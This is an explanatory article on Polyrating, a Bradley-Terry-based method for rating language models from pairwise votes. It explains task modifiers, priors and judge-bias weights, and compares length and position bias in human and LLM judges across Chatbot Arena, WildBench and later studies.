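# Polyrating: a rating system for language models that accounts for judge bias

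## How pairwise votes become ratings

Polyrating is a statistical method for ranking language models from judgments about which of two answers is better. Jasper Dekoninck, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich described it in *Polyrating*, released in September 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A November 2026 revision replaced some of the conference figures. The method adds terms to the formula behind most public chatbot leaderboards to account for whatever sways the judges and for each model's strengths on particular kinds of task.

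The older way to test a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Dekoninck and colleagues list the usual problems with benchmarks: questions leak into training data, keys contain errors, and a good score may not carry over to real use. Preference votes don't require a key, because a judge only has to pick the better of two answers. This works as well for a poem or a business letter as for an arithmetic problem.

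### Comparisons and judges

In a comparison, two models answer the same prompt and a judge prefers one answer or calls a tie. *Polyrating* calls each comparison a "game" because its method descends from chess ratings. Each record holds the prompt, the two models, the judge and the result.

The judge may be a person or another large language model (LLM). An LLM judge costs far less than a person but is less reliable at predicting what people want. The paper uses one large source of votes from each kind of judge.

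The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS opened in May 2023. A visitor chats with two anonymous models side by side and then votes, so the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). The full dataset that Dekoninck and colleagues used has more than a million questions, including large numbers in Chinese and about computer code. They used a smaller public release to study bias.

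Chatbot Arena was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It is now a company, and at the time of the last renaming it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It makes money by selling evaluations, which had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The public leaderboard is still based on blind votes. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall board with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings in the Chinese technology press.

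The decisions by an LLM judge come from WildBench, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues released in 2024. Its prompts are difficult requests from real users. *WB-Elo Computation*, a technical note on converting WildBench results into ratings, gives the number of prompts as 1,024. WildBench and Chatbot Arena use different prompts as well as different judges, which makes it harder to compare the two kinds of judge.

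### From a rating gap to a win probability

A leaderboard condenses all these records into one number per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model $i$ a positive score $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

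A model with three times its opponent's score $\gamma$ should win three comparisons in four. Leaderboards show this score as a rating $R$ on a logarithmic scale, so that equal differences in rating mean equal odds anywhere on the board.

There is a discrepancy here between the paper's text and its numbers. The text defines the score as $\gamma = \exp(R/400)$. Conventional Elo ratings, the chess system that Chatbot Arena borrowed, use $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$, which gives

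$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

The choice matters a good deal for what a point is worth:

| Lead in points | Win probability with $\exp(R/400)$ | Win probability with $10^{R/400}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| 41 | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| 50 | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| 200 | 62.2% | 76.0% |

Polyrating's published ratings appear to use base 10, so a Polyrating point is best read as an ordinary Elo point. Chatbot Arena's own ranking code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, sets the base to 10 and the scale to 400. In December 2023 LMSYS, in another post titled *Chatbot Arena*, rated OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112, a gap of 105 points. Polyrating's leaderboard has the same two models at 1265 and 1161, a gap of 104. With the natural exponential, the same win rate would require about 242 points,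 because the two scales differ by a factor of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the two sets of votes differ and a base rating in Polyrating is not quite the same as a plain Bradley–Terry rating, but those differences are very unlikely to cancel a factor of 2.3.

The paper's conventional leaderboard, fitted for comparison, rates OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1283 and Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct, an older open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114. Dividing the 169-point gap by 400 gives 0.4225, and 10 to the power of −0.4225 is about 0.378. The probability that GPT-4o wins is then 1/(1 + 0.378), or about 73%. The odds are much closer to even at the top of the board. According to the paper, 50 points separate first and tenth place in Chatbot Arena, so the best model should beat the tenth best in about 57% of comparisons. The two leading Gemini models were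 7 points apart in November 2026, which gives the higher-rated one a 51% chance of winning.

### Fitting the ratings

Going the other way, from votes to ratings, means finding the numbers that would have predicted the votes best. The measure of a bad prediction is the log loss. For each comparison, write $r = 1$ if model $m_1$ won and $r = 0$ if model $m_0$ won. Over a dataset $D$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(D, R) = -\sum_{g \in D} \Big( r \log P(m_1 \succ m_0) + (1 - r)\log P(m_0 \succ m_1) \Big).$$

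When one model wins, only one of the two terms counts, the logarithm of the probability that the ratings gave to the winner. If the ratings give GPT-4o a 73% chance of beating Mixtral, a win for GPT-4o adds about 0.32 to the loss and a win for Mixtral adds about 1.29. A 50% forecast would add 0.69 either way. A confident prediction therefore adds less to the loss than an even forecast when it is right, and more when it is wrong. The fitting procedure adjusts all the ratings together to make the total loss as low as possible.

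The formula has no outcome for a tie. Chatbot Arena sets $r = 0.5$ in that case, and Polyrating does the same, so a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Suppose model A beats model B 60 times, loses 30 times and ties 10 times. Model A's score is 65 out of 100, so the best-fitting probability is 65% and the rating gap is about 108 points. A "win probability" on such a leaderboard is therefore an expected score, which includes half the probability of a tie.

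To check whether this crude treatment of ties makes predictions worse, Dekoninck and colleagues tried two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties their own probability. On Chatbot Arena votes not used for fitting, the Davidson model predicted almost exactly as well as the plain version and the Rao–Kupper model did worse, so they kept the plain version.

Chatbot Arena first used Elo's original procedure, which slightly adjusts two ratings after every comparison. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it makes the result depend on the order of the votes. Replaying the same votes backwards gave noticeably different ratings. LMSYS later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, explaining that the skill of a language model with fixed weights does not change and that it had the whole history of votes and could fit them all at once.

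Ratings from a finite number of votes are uncertain, and Polyrating estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws votes at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new dataset of the same size, and then refits the ratings. Repeating this many times shows how much each rating varies, which gives the plus-or-minus figures in the paper's tables. GPT-4o's rating of 1283, for instance, has a margin of 3.2 points.

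### Why a leaderboard pins one model

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between ratings. If models A, B and C have ratings of 1200, 1100 and 1000, A should beat B 64% of the time, B should beat C 64%, and A should beat C 76%. Adding 40 points to each rating gives 1240, 1140 and 1040. The gaps don't change, so the probabilities and the log loss don't either. This property is called shift-invariance, and it means that no number of votes could favour one set of ratings over the other.

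Polyrating proves that if at least one model has been compared with all the others, any two sets of best-fitting ratings differ only by a constant added to every rating. Leaderboards usually set this constant by fixing one model's rating. Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct at 1114 and set every other rating relative to it. Within a single leaderboard, the choice of constant changes the ratings but not the order of the models or any predicted result.

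### Three complaints about univariate ratings

Dekoninck and colleagues call these ratings univariate, meaning that each model gets a single number and a leaderboard for another task requires a separate fit. They identify three problems with univariate ratings.

The formula has no term for the judge's habits. If voters lean towards longer answers, a model that writes at length will collect more wins, and the fit can only attribute those wins to the model's rating. Polyrating gives such influences their own weights. The criticism is now less true of current practice. The paper acknowledges that AlpacaEval, another evaluation with an LLM judge, corrects for length, but objects that the correction does not translate into rating points. According to *arena rank*, LMArena's description of its open-source ranking code, the company produces its "style-controlled" leaderboards with an extension of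 the Bradley–Terry model that includes features of the context.

Dekoninck and colleagues, in their ICLR slides, price a human vote at $0.10 to $1.00, so 50,000 votes cost $5,000 to $50,000. The formula shows why so many are useful. Between two evenly matched models, with no ties, 100 comparisons leave a standard error of 5 percentage points in the win rate, or about 35 rating points, which is too large to separate first place from tenth with any confidence. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 3.5 rating points. Chatbot Arena gets its votes from visitors who come to try the models, so the cost falls mainly on developers who want human ratings for their own task. With a univariate system, they have to start from nothing each time, even when many votes on other tasks or results from cheap benchmarks already exist. Polyrating uses that other evidence through priors, which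 are assumptions about the likely size of each added term.

The remaining problem is that shift-invariance makes ratings hard to compare across leaderboards. If model A beats C more often on Chinese prompts, the gap between them might widen from 200 points to 280 while the gap between A and B stays at 100. With C pinned at 1000 on both leaderboards, A rises from 1200 to 1280 and B from 1100 to 1180. Both appear to be better on Chinese prompts, but the votes fit equally well if A and B are unchanged and C is 80 points worse. The paper's conventional leaderboard has this problem with real models. GPT-4o rates 52 points higher on Chinese prompts than it does overall, while Mixtral shows no change because its rating is fixed at 1114 on every task.

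## The rating equation and what its terms mean

Polyrating keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a rating gap into a win probability, but it lets a model's rating change from one comparison to the next. Dekoninck and colleagues write the rating of model $m$ in comparison $g$ as

$$R^m(g) = R^m_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \alpha_j f_j(g, i) + \sum_{j=1}^{d'} \beta^m_j f'_j(g, i),$$

where $i$ records whether the model gave the first or the second answer. The base rating $R^m_{\text{base}}$ applies to every comparison the model takes part in. Each $f_j$ is a feature, a number such as the length of the model's answer. Its shared weight $\alpha_j$ is the same for all models, because it describes the judge. The features $f'_j$ in the last sum have a separate weight $\beta^m_j$ for each model. For a task, the feature is 1 if the prompt belongs to the task and 0 otherwise, so the weight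 is a task modifier, the points that the model gains or loses on that task.

The code that Dekoninck and colleagues published with the paper includes a chess example with the same distinction. Every player gets the same bonus for playing at home, but each has their own adjustment for blitz games.

Only the difference between the two ratings affects the prediction, so a shared weight matters only when the two answers differ on that feature. Suppose the feature is the base-10 logarithm of the answer's length and its shared weight is 100. An answer twice as long as the other then gets 100 × 0.30 = 30 extra points, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. A shared weight for Chinese prompts would not affect the prediction, because it would add the same number to both ratings. Task terms therefore need a separate weight for each model.

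The published leaderboard has modifiers for English, Chinese, hard and code prompts. ("Hard" prompts meet at least six of Chatbot Arena's seven criteria, such as complexity and the need for domain knowledge.) GPT-4o has a base rating of 1297 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1286. On a hard coding prompt in English, three modifiers apply at once:

- GPT-4o: 1297 − 13 + 13 + 15 = 1312
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 1286 − 29 + 14 + 44 = 1315

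GPT-4o's 11-point lead becomes a 3-point deficit, well within the margins of error. Adding modifiers this way assumes that a model's bonus for code is the same in every language and at every level of difficulty. An extra modifier for a combination of these features would relax that assumption. The paper uses one for Chinese coding prompts in a separate experiment, but the leaderboard has none.

Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model often include linear terms like these. For example, *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) gives each recommendation algorithm a base strength and its own weights for the characteristics of a dataset. It ranks the algorithms on a new dataset by adding each one's base strength to its weighted characteristics. Polyrating combines such model-specific weights with shared weights for the judge, and puts priors on both.

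### Priors and fitting

The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty for every weight that departs from zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \mathcal{L}(D, R) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} \left(\frac{\alpha_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m,\,j} \left(\frac{\beta^m_j}{\sigma'_j}\right)^2.$$

This is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which balances fit to the votes against assumptions made beforehand. Here the assumption is a normal prior, under which each weight probably lies near zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. The code's example sets $\sigma$ to 50, so a modifier of 50 points adds 0.5 to the loss and a modifier of 100 adds 2.

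A prior with a spread of 50 points counts for about as much as 48 comparisons between evenly matched models, because that many comparisons leave a standard error of about 50 points. Suppose the other ratings are already known and the votes on a task alone would raise a model's rating by 80 points. With this prior, the fitted modifier would be about 40 points after 48 comparisons and about 76 after 1,000. In their experiments on new tasks, Dekoninck and colleagues chose the spread by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted votes held back from the fit.

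The base rating has no penalty in this formula. By default, the code starts each player at 1500 with a spread of 500, but this has about as much weight as half a comparison.

The objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The logistic loss $\log(1 + e^x)$ is convex, each rating gap is a linear function of the weights, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. The penalties are sums of squares, which are also convex, and adding convex functions gives a convex function. Dekoninck and colleagues fit the model-specific parameters with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to step towards the minimum. For the shared weights they use L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent steps. No run took more than six hours on one processor, even with a million comparisons, 100 models and 10 tasks. Glicko, an approximate rating system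 designed for very large numbers of players, predicted Chatbot Arena votes by far the worst of the systems they tried.

The margins of error come from bootstrapping, the repeated refitting on resampled votes described earlier. The detailed tables use pivotal intervals, which run from $2\hat{R} - \hat{R}_{\text{high}}$ to $2\hat{R} - \hat{R}_{\text{low}}$, where $\hat{R}$ is the original estimate and $\hat{R}_{\text{low}}$ and $\hat{R}_{\text{high}}$ are the lower and upper ends of the refitted estimates. (The formula printed in the paper omits the 2, so it gives offsets from the estimate.) These intervals can be asymmetric. For example, GPT-4o's English modifier of −13 has an interval from about −23 to −9. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which votes were collected, because every refit uses the same pool of models and the same choice of tags.

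### What unlimited data would settle

Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, Polyrating's priors do not permanently distort its ratings. They divide the comparisons into those that belong to a task and those that don't, and fit one base rating and one task modifier per model. As both sets grow without limit, Polyrating's ratings for each set converge to those from fitting that set separately, up to a constant added to every model's rating.

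This is because the log loss grows with every vote while the penalty doesn't. The proof is by contradiction. If Polyrating's task ratings converged to values other than those from the separate fit, then with enough votes, switching to the separate fit's ratings would lower the average loss by more than it raised the average penalty, so the original ratings could not have been optimal.

The proof assumes that comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, that in each set some model has been compared with all the others, and that the best-fitting ratings stay within fixed bounds. The last condition excludes a model that wins every comparison, because its best-fitting rating is infinite.

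The theorem covers one task and no bias terms, a much simpler case than the published leaderboard or the bias experiments, and one should not expect its result to hold for them. A weight for length is meant to remove the effect of length, so including one should make the ratings differ from those of a separate fit. When tags overlap, the ratings must also satisfy the assumption that modifiers add up, which a separate fit for each task does not make.

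The phrase "up to a constant" matters more for a leaderboard. With enough votes, we can estimate the gaps between models on Chinese prompts to any precision, but we still can't determine the constant. Whether GPT-4o's rating goes up or down on Chinese depends on the constant.

### How the priors set the zero point

In Polyrating, the priors determine the constant added to each task's modifiers. Adding 40 points to every model's Chinese modifier changes no prediction, but it changes the penalty from the priors, which is a sum of squares and is smallest when the modifiers average zero. At the optimum, each task's modifiers therefore average exactly zero across the models. In the published ratings, the average over the 114 models is within about 3 points of zero for each of the four tasks.

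Polyrating removes shift-invariance between tasks by adopting the convention that the average model is equally good at every task. The leaderboard as a whole still needs an anchor, which is again Mixtral's base rating of 1114.

The Chinese ratings show what the convention changes. Yi-large-preview, in the table below, comes from the Chinese company 01.AI.

| | GPT-4o | Yi-large-preview | Mixtral | GPT-4o's lead over Yi |
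|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, overall | 1283 | 1233 | 1114 | 50 |
| Chinese modifier | +52 | +84 | 0 | |
| Chinese rating | 1335 | 1317 | 1114 | 18 |
| Polyrating, base | 1297 | 1237 | 1114 | 60 |
| Chinese modifier | −3 | +37 | −37 | |
| Chinese rating | 1294 | 1274 | 1077 | 20 |

The two methods make almost identical predictions for GPT-4o on Chinese prompts, even though it gains 52 points on Chinese in one and loses 3 in the other. GPT-4o leads Yi on these prompts by 18 points in the separate fits and by 20 under Polyrating, so it should win about 53% of their comparisons either way. Its lead over Mixtral is 221 points in one and 217 in the other.

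Most of the apparent disagreement comes from fixing Mixtral's rating in the separate fits. Under Polyrating, Mixtral loses 37 points on Chinese prompts. In the separate fits, that loss appears as a gain for most other models. There, 94 of the 114 models appear to gain on Chinese, although most had no special training in the language, compared with only 47 under Polyrating.

The 13 largest gains all go to models from Chinese developers. ChatGLM-6B, an early one, has the largest under Polyrating, at 199 points, and gains 252 in the separate fits. Dekoninck and colleagues take this pattern and the lower count as signs that the modifiers make sense, but neither is strong evidence that zero is in the right place. When modifiers average zero, it isn't surprising for somewhat under half to be positive, especially if a few models have very large gains. Moving the zero point also can't change which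 gains are largest.

The Chinese modifiers from the separate fits average a little over 40 points. Subtracting that average from each modifier would achieve much of what Polyrating does, without any priors. GPT-4o's modifier would be about +10 and Yi's about +42, compared with −3 and +37 in Polyrating. The remaining difference arises largely because the separate fits measure gains from an overall rating, while Polyrating measures them from the base rating.

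Averaging over 114 models is still better than relying on Mixtral alone, but it makes every modifier depend on which models are in the pool. For example, a pool might contain eight general models and two trained mainly on Chinese, with the Chinese-trained models performing 100 points better, relative to the general models, on Chinese prompts than on other prompts. With plenty of votes, the Chinese modifiers would be about −20 for the general models and +80 for the Chinese-trained ones. If six more Chinese-trained models of the same kind were added, the groups would be equal in size and the modifiers would become −50 and +50, so the general models' modifier would fall by 30 points even though their answers hadn't changed.

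Likewise, adding 30 models with Chinese modifiers of +60 to the real leaderboard would lower every existing model's Chinese modifier by about 12 points, taking GPT-4o's from −3 to about −15. Modifiers from two editions of such a leaderboard are therefore directly comparable only if the pool of models is the same.

Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that strengths and weaknesses are relative to the other models on the leaderboard, so the ratings would not show it if all the models were good at one task and poor at another. They argue that no system based only on preferences can avoid this, and that an absolute measure needs other data, such as a benchmark. This limit qualifies the claim in their abstract that Polyrating "enables direct comparisons of ratings across different tasks". A modifier of −19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chinese means that its advantage over the average model is 19 points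 smaller there than its base rating implies, but its Chinese answers may still be as good as its answers in other languages.

### What the base rating measures

When the equation includes task terms, the base rating measures a model's performance only on prompts with no task tag. On a prompt that belongs to a tagged task, the model's rating is the base rating plus a modifier. The proof of the convergence theorem describes the base rating as the rating on comparisons outside the task. The paper's introduction says it reflects "overall performance across tasks", which is a fair description when there are no task terms.

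On the published leaderboard, an untagged prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, is not hard and does not call for code. An easy question in Spanish is one example. The base rating therefore applies mainly to such prompts, although votes on other prompts influence it a little through the priors and the additive form.

Meta's Llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, is 17th in the conventional overall ranking, with 1202 points, and 26th by Polyrating's base rating, with 1187. Its 67-point gain on English raises the base rating to 1254 for ordinary English prompts, which puts it about sixth. Its overall rank would badly mislead someone choosing a model for English-speaking customers.

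The base rating also depends on the choice of tags. Without the English tag, Llama's strength in English would raise its base rating. A better measure of a model's overall performance would be its base rating plus the sum of its modifiers, each multiplied by the share of prompts with that modifier's tag. This measure would depend on the mix of prompts, as a conventional rating does, but the mix would be explicit and users could replace it with their own.

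### Redundant prompts and models

Elo-style ratings have drawn broader criticism for this dependence on the mix. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposed that adding redundant copies of a task or competitor should not change an evaluation, and pointed out that Elo does not meet this requirement. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) applied the argument to chatbot leaderboards.

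Liu and colleagues first simulated developers who keep submitting whichever new model would top the ratings. Under Elo, the models came to specialise in the skills that the initial prompts over-represented. The researchers then took 500 real prompts and the answers of 17 models, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen from first place to well down the Elo ranking. The researchers warn that the judge may favour its own answers. This could have inflated its starting position but does not explain the fall.

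Their alternative treats evaluation as a game. One player picks prompts that separate the models, and two others pick models to compete on them. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on alone. Copies of a prompt split the original's weight, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 copies added. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another method whose ratings don't change when copies are added.

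This criticism still applies to Polyrating unless the redundant prompts have their own tag. If model A beats model B in 60% of 1,000 comparisons, it leads by 70 points. Adding 500 near-identical prompts on which A wins only 20% of the time puts A 23 points behind under a single rating. If those prompts have their own tag, the modifiers absorb most of the change, and with a prior spread of 50 points A's base lead stays above 60. Without a tag, Polyrating counts every copy as a new vote, as Elo does. The prompts that Liu and colleagues copied had nothing in common except that one model did badly on them, so tags for language or code would not have isolated them. Dekoninck and colleagues list the need to choose features by hand as a limitation.

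Redundant models cause an additional problem in Polyrating. Near-copies of one model shift the average that defines zero for every task, as the six extra Chinese-trained models did in the earlier example.

However, a leaderboard may have good reason to count repeated prompts. If thousands of people ask for help with similar spreadsheets, that is a reason to give spreadsheets more weight. Liu and colleagues note that ignoring redundant votes runs against the spirit of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Elo has also held up well in some practical tests. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) added eight clones to a simulated pool of eight agents and measured how efficiently various methods recovered the order of the originals. A version of Elo fitted to all the results at once had an average error of 0.017 for the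 top three places. The same kind of fit with Nash averaging, a game-theoretic method designed to ignore clones, had an error of 0.178. But the clones were copies of randomly chosen agents, so the test is weak evidence about how Elo handles prompts selected to hurt one model.

The equilibrium method also needs data that Chatbot Arena does not have. Liu and colleagues had a judge compare every pair of models on every prompt, whereas a typical Arena prompt has two answers and one vote. Polyrating can use those votes as they are.

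## Judge bias in people and in language models

Dekoninck and colleagues used Polyrating's shared weights to measure how six features of an answer influence people and LLM judges. They fitted one set of weights to the publicly released Chatbot Arena votes and another to the WildBench judgments. The table gives each feature's average effect in rating points, with margins of two standard deviations.

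| Feature | Measure | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Base-10 logarithm of the answer's length | 40.8 ± 2.3 | 48.5 ± 1.4 |
| Position | 1 for one place in the pair, 0 for the other | 2.7 ± 2.4 | 37.5 ± 1.1 |
| Formality | Score from a formality classifier | −15.2 ± 1.4 | −4.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sentiment | Score from a sentiment classifier built for tweets | 7.9 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 0.7 |
| Repetitiveness | Five times the share of repeated words | −4.6 ± 1.8 | 9.1 ± 1.0 |
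| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease score, scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 10.8 ± 1.8 | −3.9 ± 1.0 |

The Flesch formula gives higher scores to text with short sentences and short words. It was designed for English prose, so its scores mean little for an answer in Chinese or one that is mostly code. A classifier trained on tweets is also not well suited to long chatbot answers. Length and position can be measured much more reliably. But Dekoninck and colleagues do not say which position they coded as 1, so the table shows the size of the position preference but not its direction.

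### Weight and average influence

The average influence depends on the answers as well as the judge. It multiplies the shared weight $\alpha$ by the average absolute difference in the feature between two competing answers:

$$\text{average influence} = \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}_g\,\big|f(g,0) - f(g,1)\big|.$$

The weight for length is 131 with people and 252 with LLM judges. Doubling an answer's length adds 0.30 to the length's base-10 logarithm, so the answer gains about 39 points with people and 76 with LLM judges. Between evenly matched models, this would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% with people and to 61% with LLM judges.

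The average influences, 41 and 48 points, are much closer together than the weights because paired answers differ less in length in the WildBench data. Dividing each influence by its weight gives an average difference in the logarithm of length of 0.31 for Chatbot Arena and 0.19 for WildBench. The longer answer is typically about twice as long as the shorter one in Chatbot Arena and about 1.6 times as long in WildBench. If the WildBench answers had differed as much as the Chatbot Arena ones, the LLM judges' average influence would have been about 79 points. The weight is therefore a better guide than the average influence to how a judge would treat a new set of answers.

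Each feature has its own scale, so different features have to be compared by their average influence rather than their weights. For human judges, formality has a weight of −120, almost as large as the weight for length. But the formality scores of two competing answers differ by only about 0.13 on average, so the average influence of formality is 15 points.

Repetitiveness is harder to interpret. An answer with ten percentage points more repeated words would lose 11 points with people and gain 38 with LLM judges. Longer texts repeat more of their words, so the weight on repetitiveness may include part of the effect of length that the logarithm misses.

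### Which biases move a ranking

The paper's introduction describes the effect of length in Chatbot Arena as a 41-point boost to ratings. This figure is easy to misread because it is an average of absolute differences, which ignores whether length favours model A or model B. If each model wrote the longer answer half the time, these effects would largely cancel out in the ratings.

Position bias usually has little effect on measured ratings when the order of the answers is random. Suppose model A is 100 points better than model B and an LLM judge gives the answer in its favoured position an extra 37.5 points. A leads by 137.5 points and wins 68.8% of comparisons when it has that position, and leads by 62.5 points and wins 58.9% when it doesn't. With random order, A wins 63.9% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 99 points, only one point below the true lead, even though the bias changes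 many individual verdicts. If A always had the favoured position, its lead would be overstated by 37.5 points.

Randomising the order of answers does not correct for length bias, because some models usually write more than others. A model that always wrote twice as much as its rivals would gain 39 points with human voters, which is most of the 50-point gap between first and tenth place in Chatbot Arena.

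Correcting for answer length has substantially changed some models' ranks. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th place in Chatbot Arena after controlling for length alone. With controls for both length and three kinds of formatting, it fell to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, on which users compare answers in the middle of their own conversations. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), correcting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

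### From a weight to a bias

Treating one of these weights as a bias and subtracting it from the ratings assumes that the feature predicts votes even after the fit accounts for which models wrote the answers, and that the feature is not part of what makes an answer good. Using a single weight to correct every comparison also assumes that the effect is the same for all judges and prompts.

The evidence that the features predict votes is strong. Eleven of the twelve weights differ from zero by more than their margins of error. The exception is the weight for sentiment among LLM judges, and the weight for position among human judges exceeds its margin only narrowly. In other data, LMSYS and Scale AI both found that people favour longer answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added tone and emojis to the same kind of regression and found that a very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the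 time.

Polyrating has no feature for formatting, so its weight for length may include some of the effect of headings and lists. This is probably a small problem, because when LMSYS added formatting to a model that already included length, the coefficient for length fell only from 0.267 to 0.249. The coefficient for lists fell much more, from 0.111 to 0.031, once the model included length.

It is much harder to show that length is not part of quality. The base ratings account for how good each model is overall, but not for a model doing unusually well on a particular prompt. A refusal of a reasonable request is short and deserves to lose, while a step-by-step solution is long and may well deserve to win. Both cases produce a positive weight for length even if the judge ignores length. LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of this problem and describes its analysis as observational.

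Scale AI's results for loading time show how easily such a regression can mislead. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, though the delay presumably didn't make the answers better. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that something missing from the regression may explain the result. Either explanation could also apply to the result for length.

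An experiment can separate the effects of length and quality by making a text longer without making it better. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, did this with ten reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. They padded each review with duplicated instructions and text copied from the paper's abstract, lengthening it from 200–300 words to 600–850. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version on a seven-point scale. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. The padded reviews also scored higher on each criterion, including how well the reviewer had supported their comments.

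The added text was useless, so the whole difference is bias. This is good evidence that length alone can sway even expert readers, and it makes it very likely that some of Polyrating's weight for length is bias too. The trial doesn't show how much, because the reviewers rated one text at a time and chatbots rarely pad their answers so crudely. With human judges, Polyrating would give 62 points to an answer three times as long as its rival, but the trial gives no way to convert its gap of 0.56 on a rating scale into those points.

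According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most earlier studies of judge bias also altered answers and observed how preferences changed. Such studies need new votes on specially written answers. Polyrating uses existing votes, which is more convenient but provides weaker evidence about causes.

The case for calling a weight a bias also differs by feature. It is strongest for position, since an answer is equally good on either side of the screen. It is weakest for readability, because it is sensible for people to prefer text that is easier to read, and a leaderboard that removed this preference would be less useful to them. The same is true of their dislike of repetition.

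The assumption of a uniform effect is false in some cases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes on answers from web-search models differently from votes on ordinary chat. It went back to a plain Bradley–Terry fit for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. The effect of tone also depends on the prompt. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

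A single length weight averages over differences between tasks. Suppose doubling an answer's length adds 60 points on open questions and 20 on coding prompts, and the shared weight comes out at 40. The correction would take 20 points too many from a coding answer twice as long as its rival. Polyrating can account for this, but only if the user suspects the difference and multiplies length by a task tag to give coding prompts their own length weight.

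Judges also differ from one another. A 2025 method called am-ELO estimates an ability for each annotator, and models a careful voter's choices as following the rating gap more closely than a careless one's. UDA, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, trains a small neural network to adjust each comparison so that the ratings from different LLM judges move closer together. Polyrating's bias experiments give every vote from the same dataset equal weight and the same correction. UDA is more flexible, but training for agreement is risky because a bias shared by all the judges would remain after the adjustment.

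### People and LLM judges on the same answers

Polyrating's comparison of people and LLM judges is weak mainly because the two groups never judged the same answers and the LLM judgments date from 2024. On WildBench's difficult requests, longer answers may more often be better. Such requests may also call for dense, technical answers with low Flesch scores, which could explain why readable answers do better with people and worse with LLM judges.

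Several later studies had people and LLMs judge the same answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of their preference for longer answers. Fifteen trained annotators judged 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, checking facts where necessary. Twelve LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs in both orders. The LLMs chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the annotators 60.2%. Ten of the twelve LLMs chose it more often than the annotators did.

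The human and LLM judges saw the same additional content, so it can't explain the gap between them unless the LLM judges were better at recognising its merits. The size of the gap also fits Polyrating's weights fairly well. For length differences typical of Chatbot Arena, those weights imply that the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win 56% of the time with people and 61% with LLM judges. The match is only rough because the percentages in *PRIMEAPE* also reflect differences in quality between the models.

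Two other studies also suggest that LLM judges favor longer answers more than people do. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and LLM judges compare spoken answers from voice assistants, and measured a length bias of 17.3% for the LLM judges and 12.9% for the people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people's preferences in 419 cases. In 248 of these (59%), it chose a longer answer over a concise one that people preferred.

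Recent LLM judges still prefer longer text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four of them compare summaries of 200 articles, showing each pair in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the lengths differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The comparison included no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have chosen differently.

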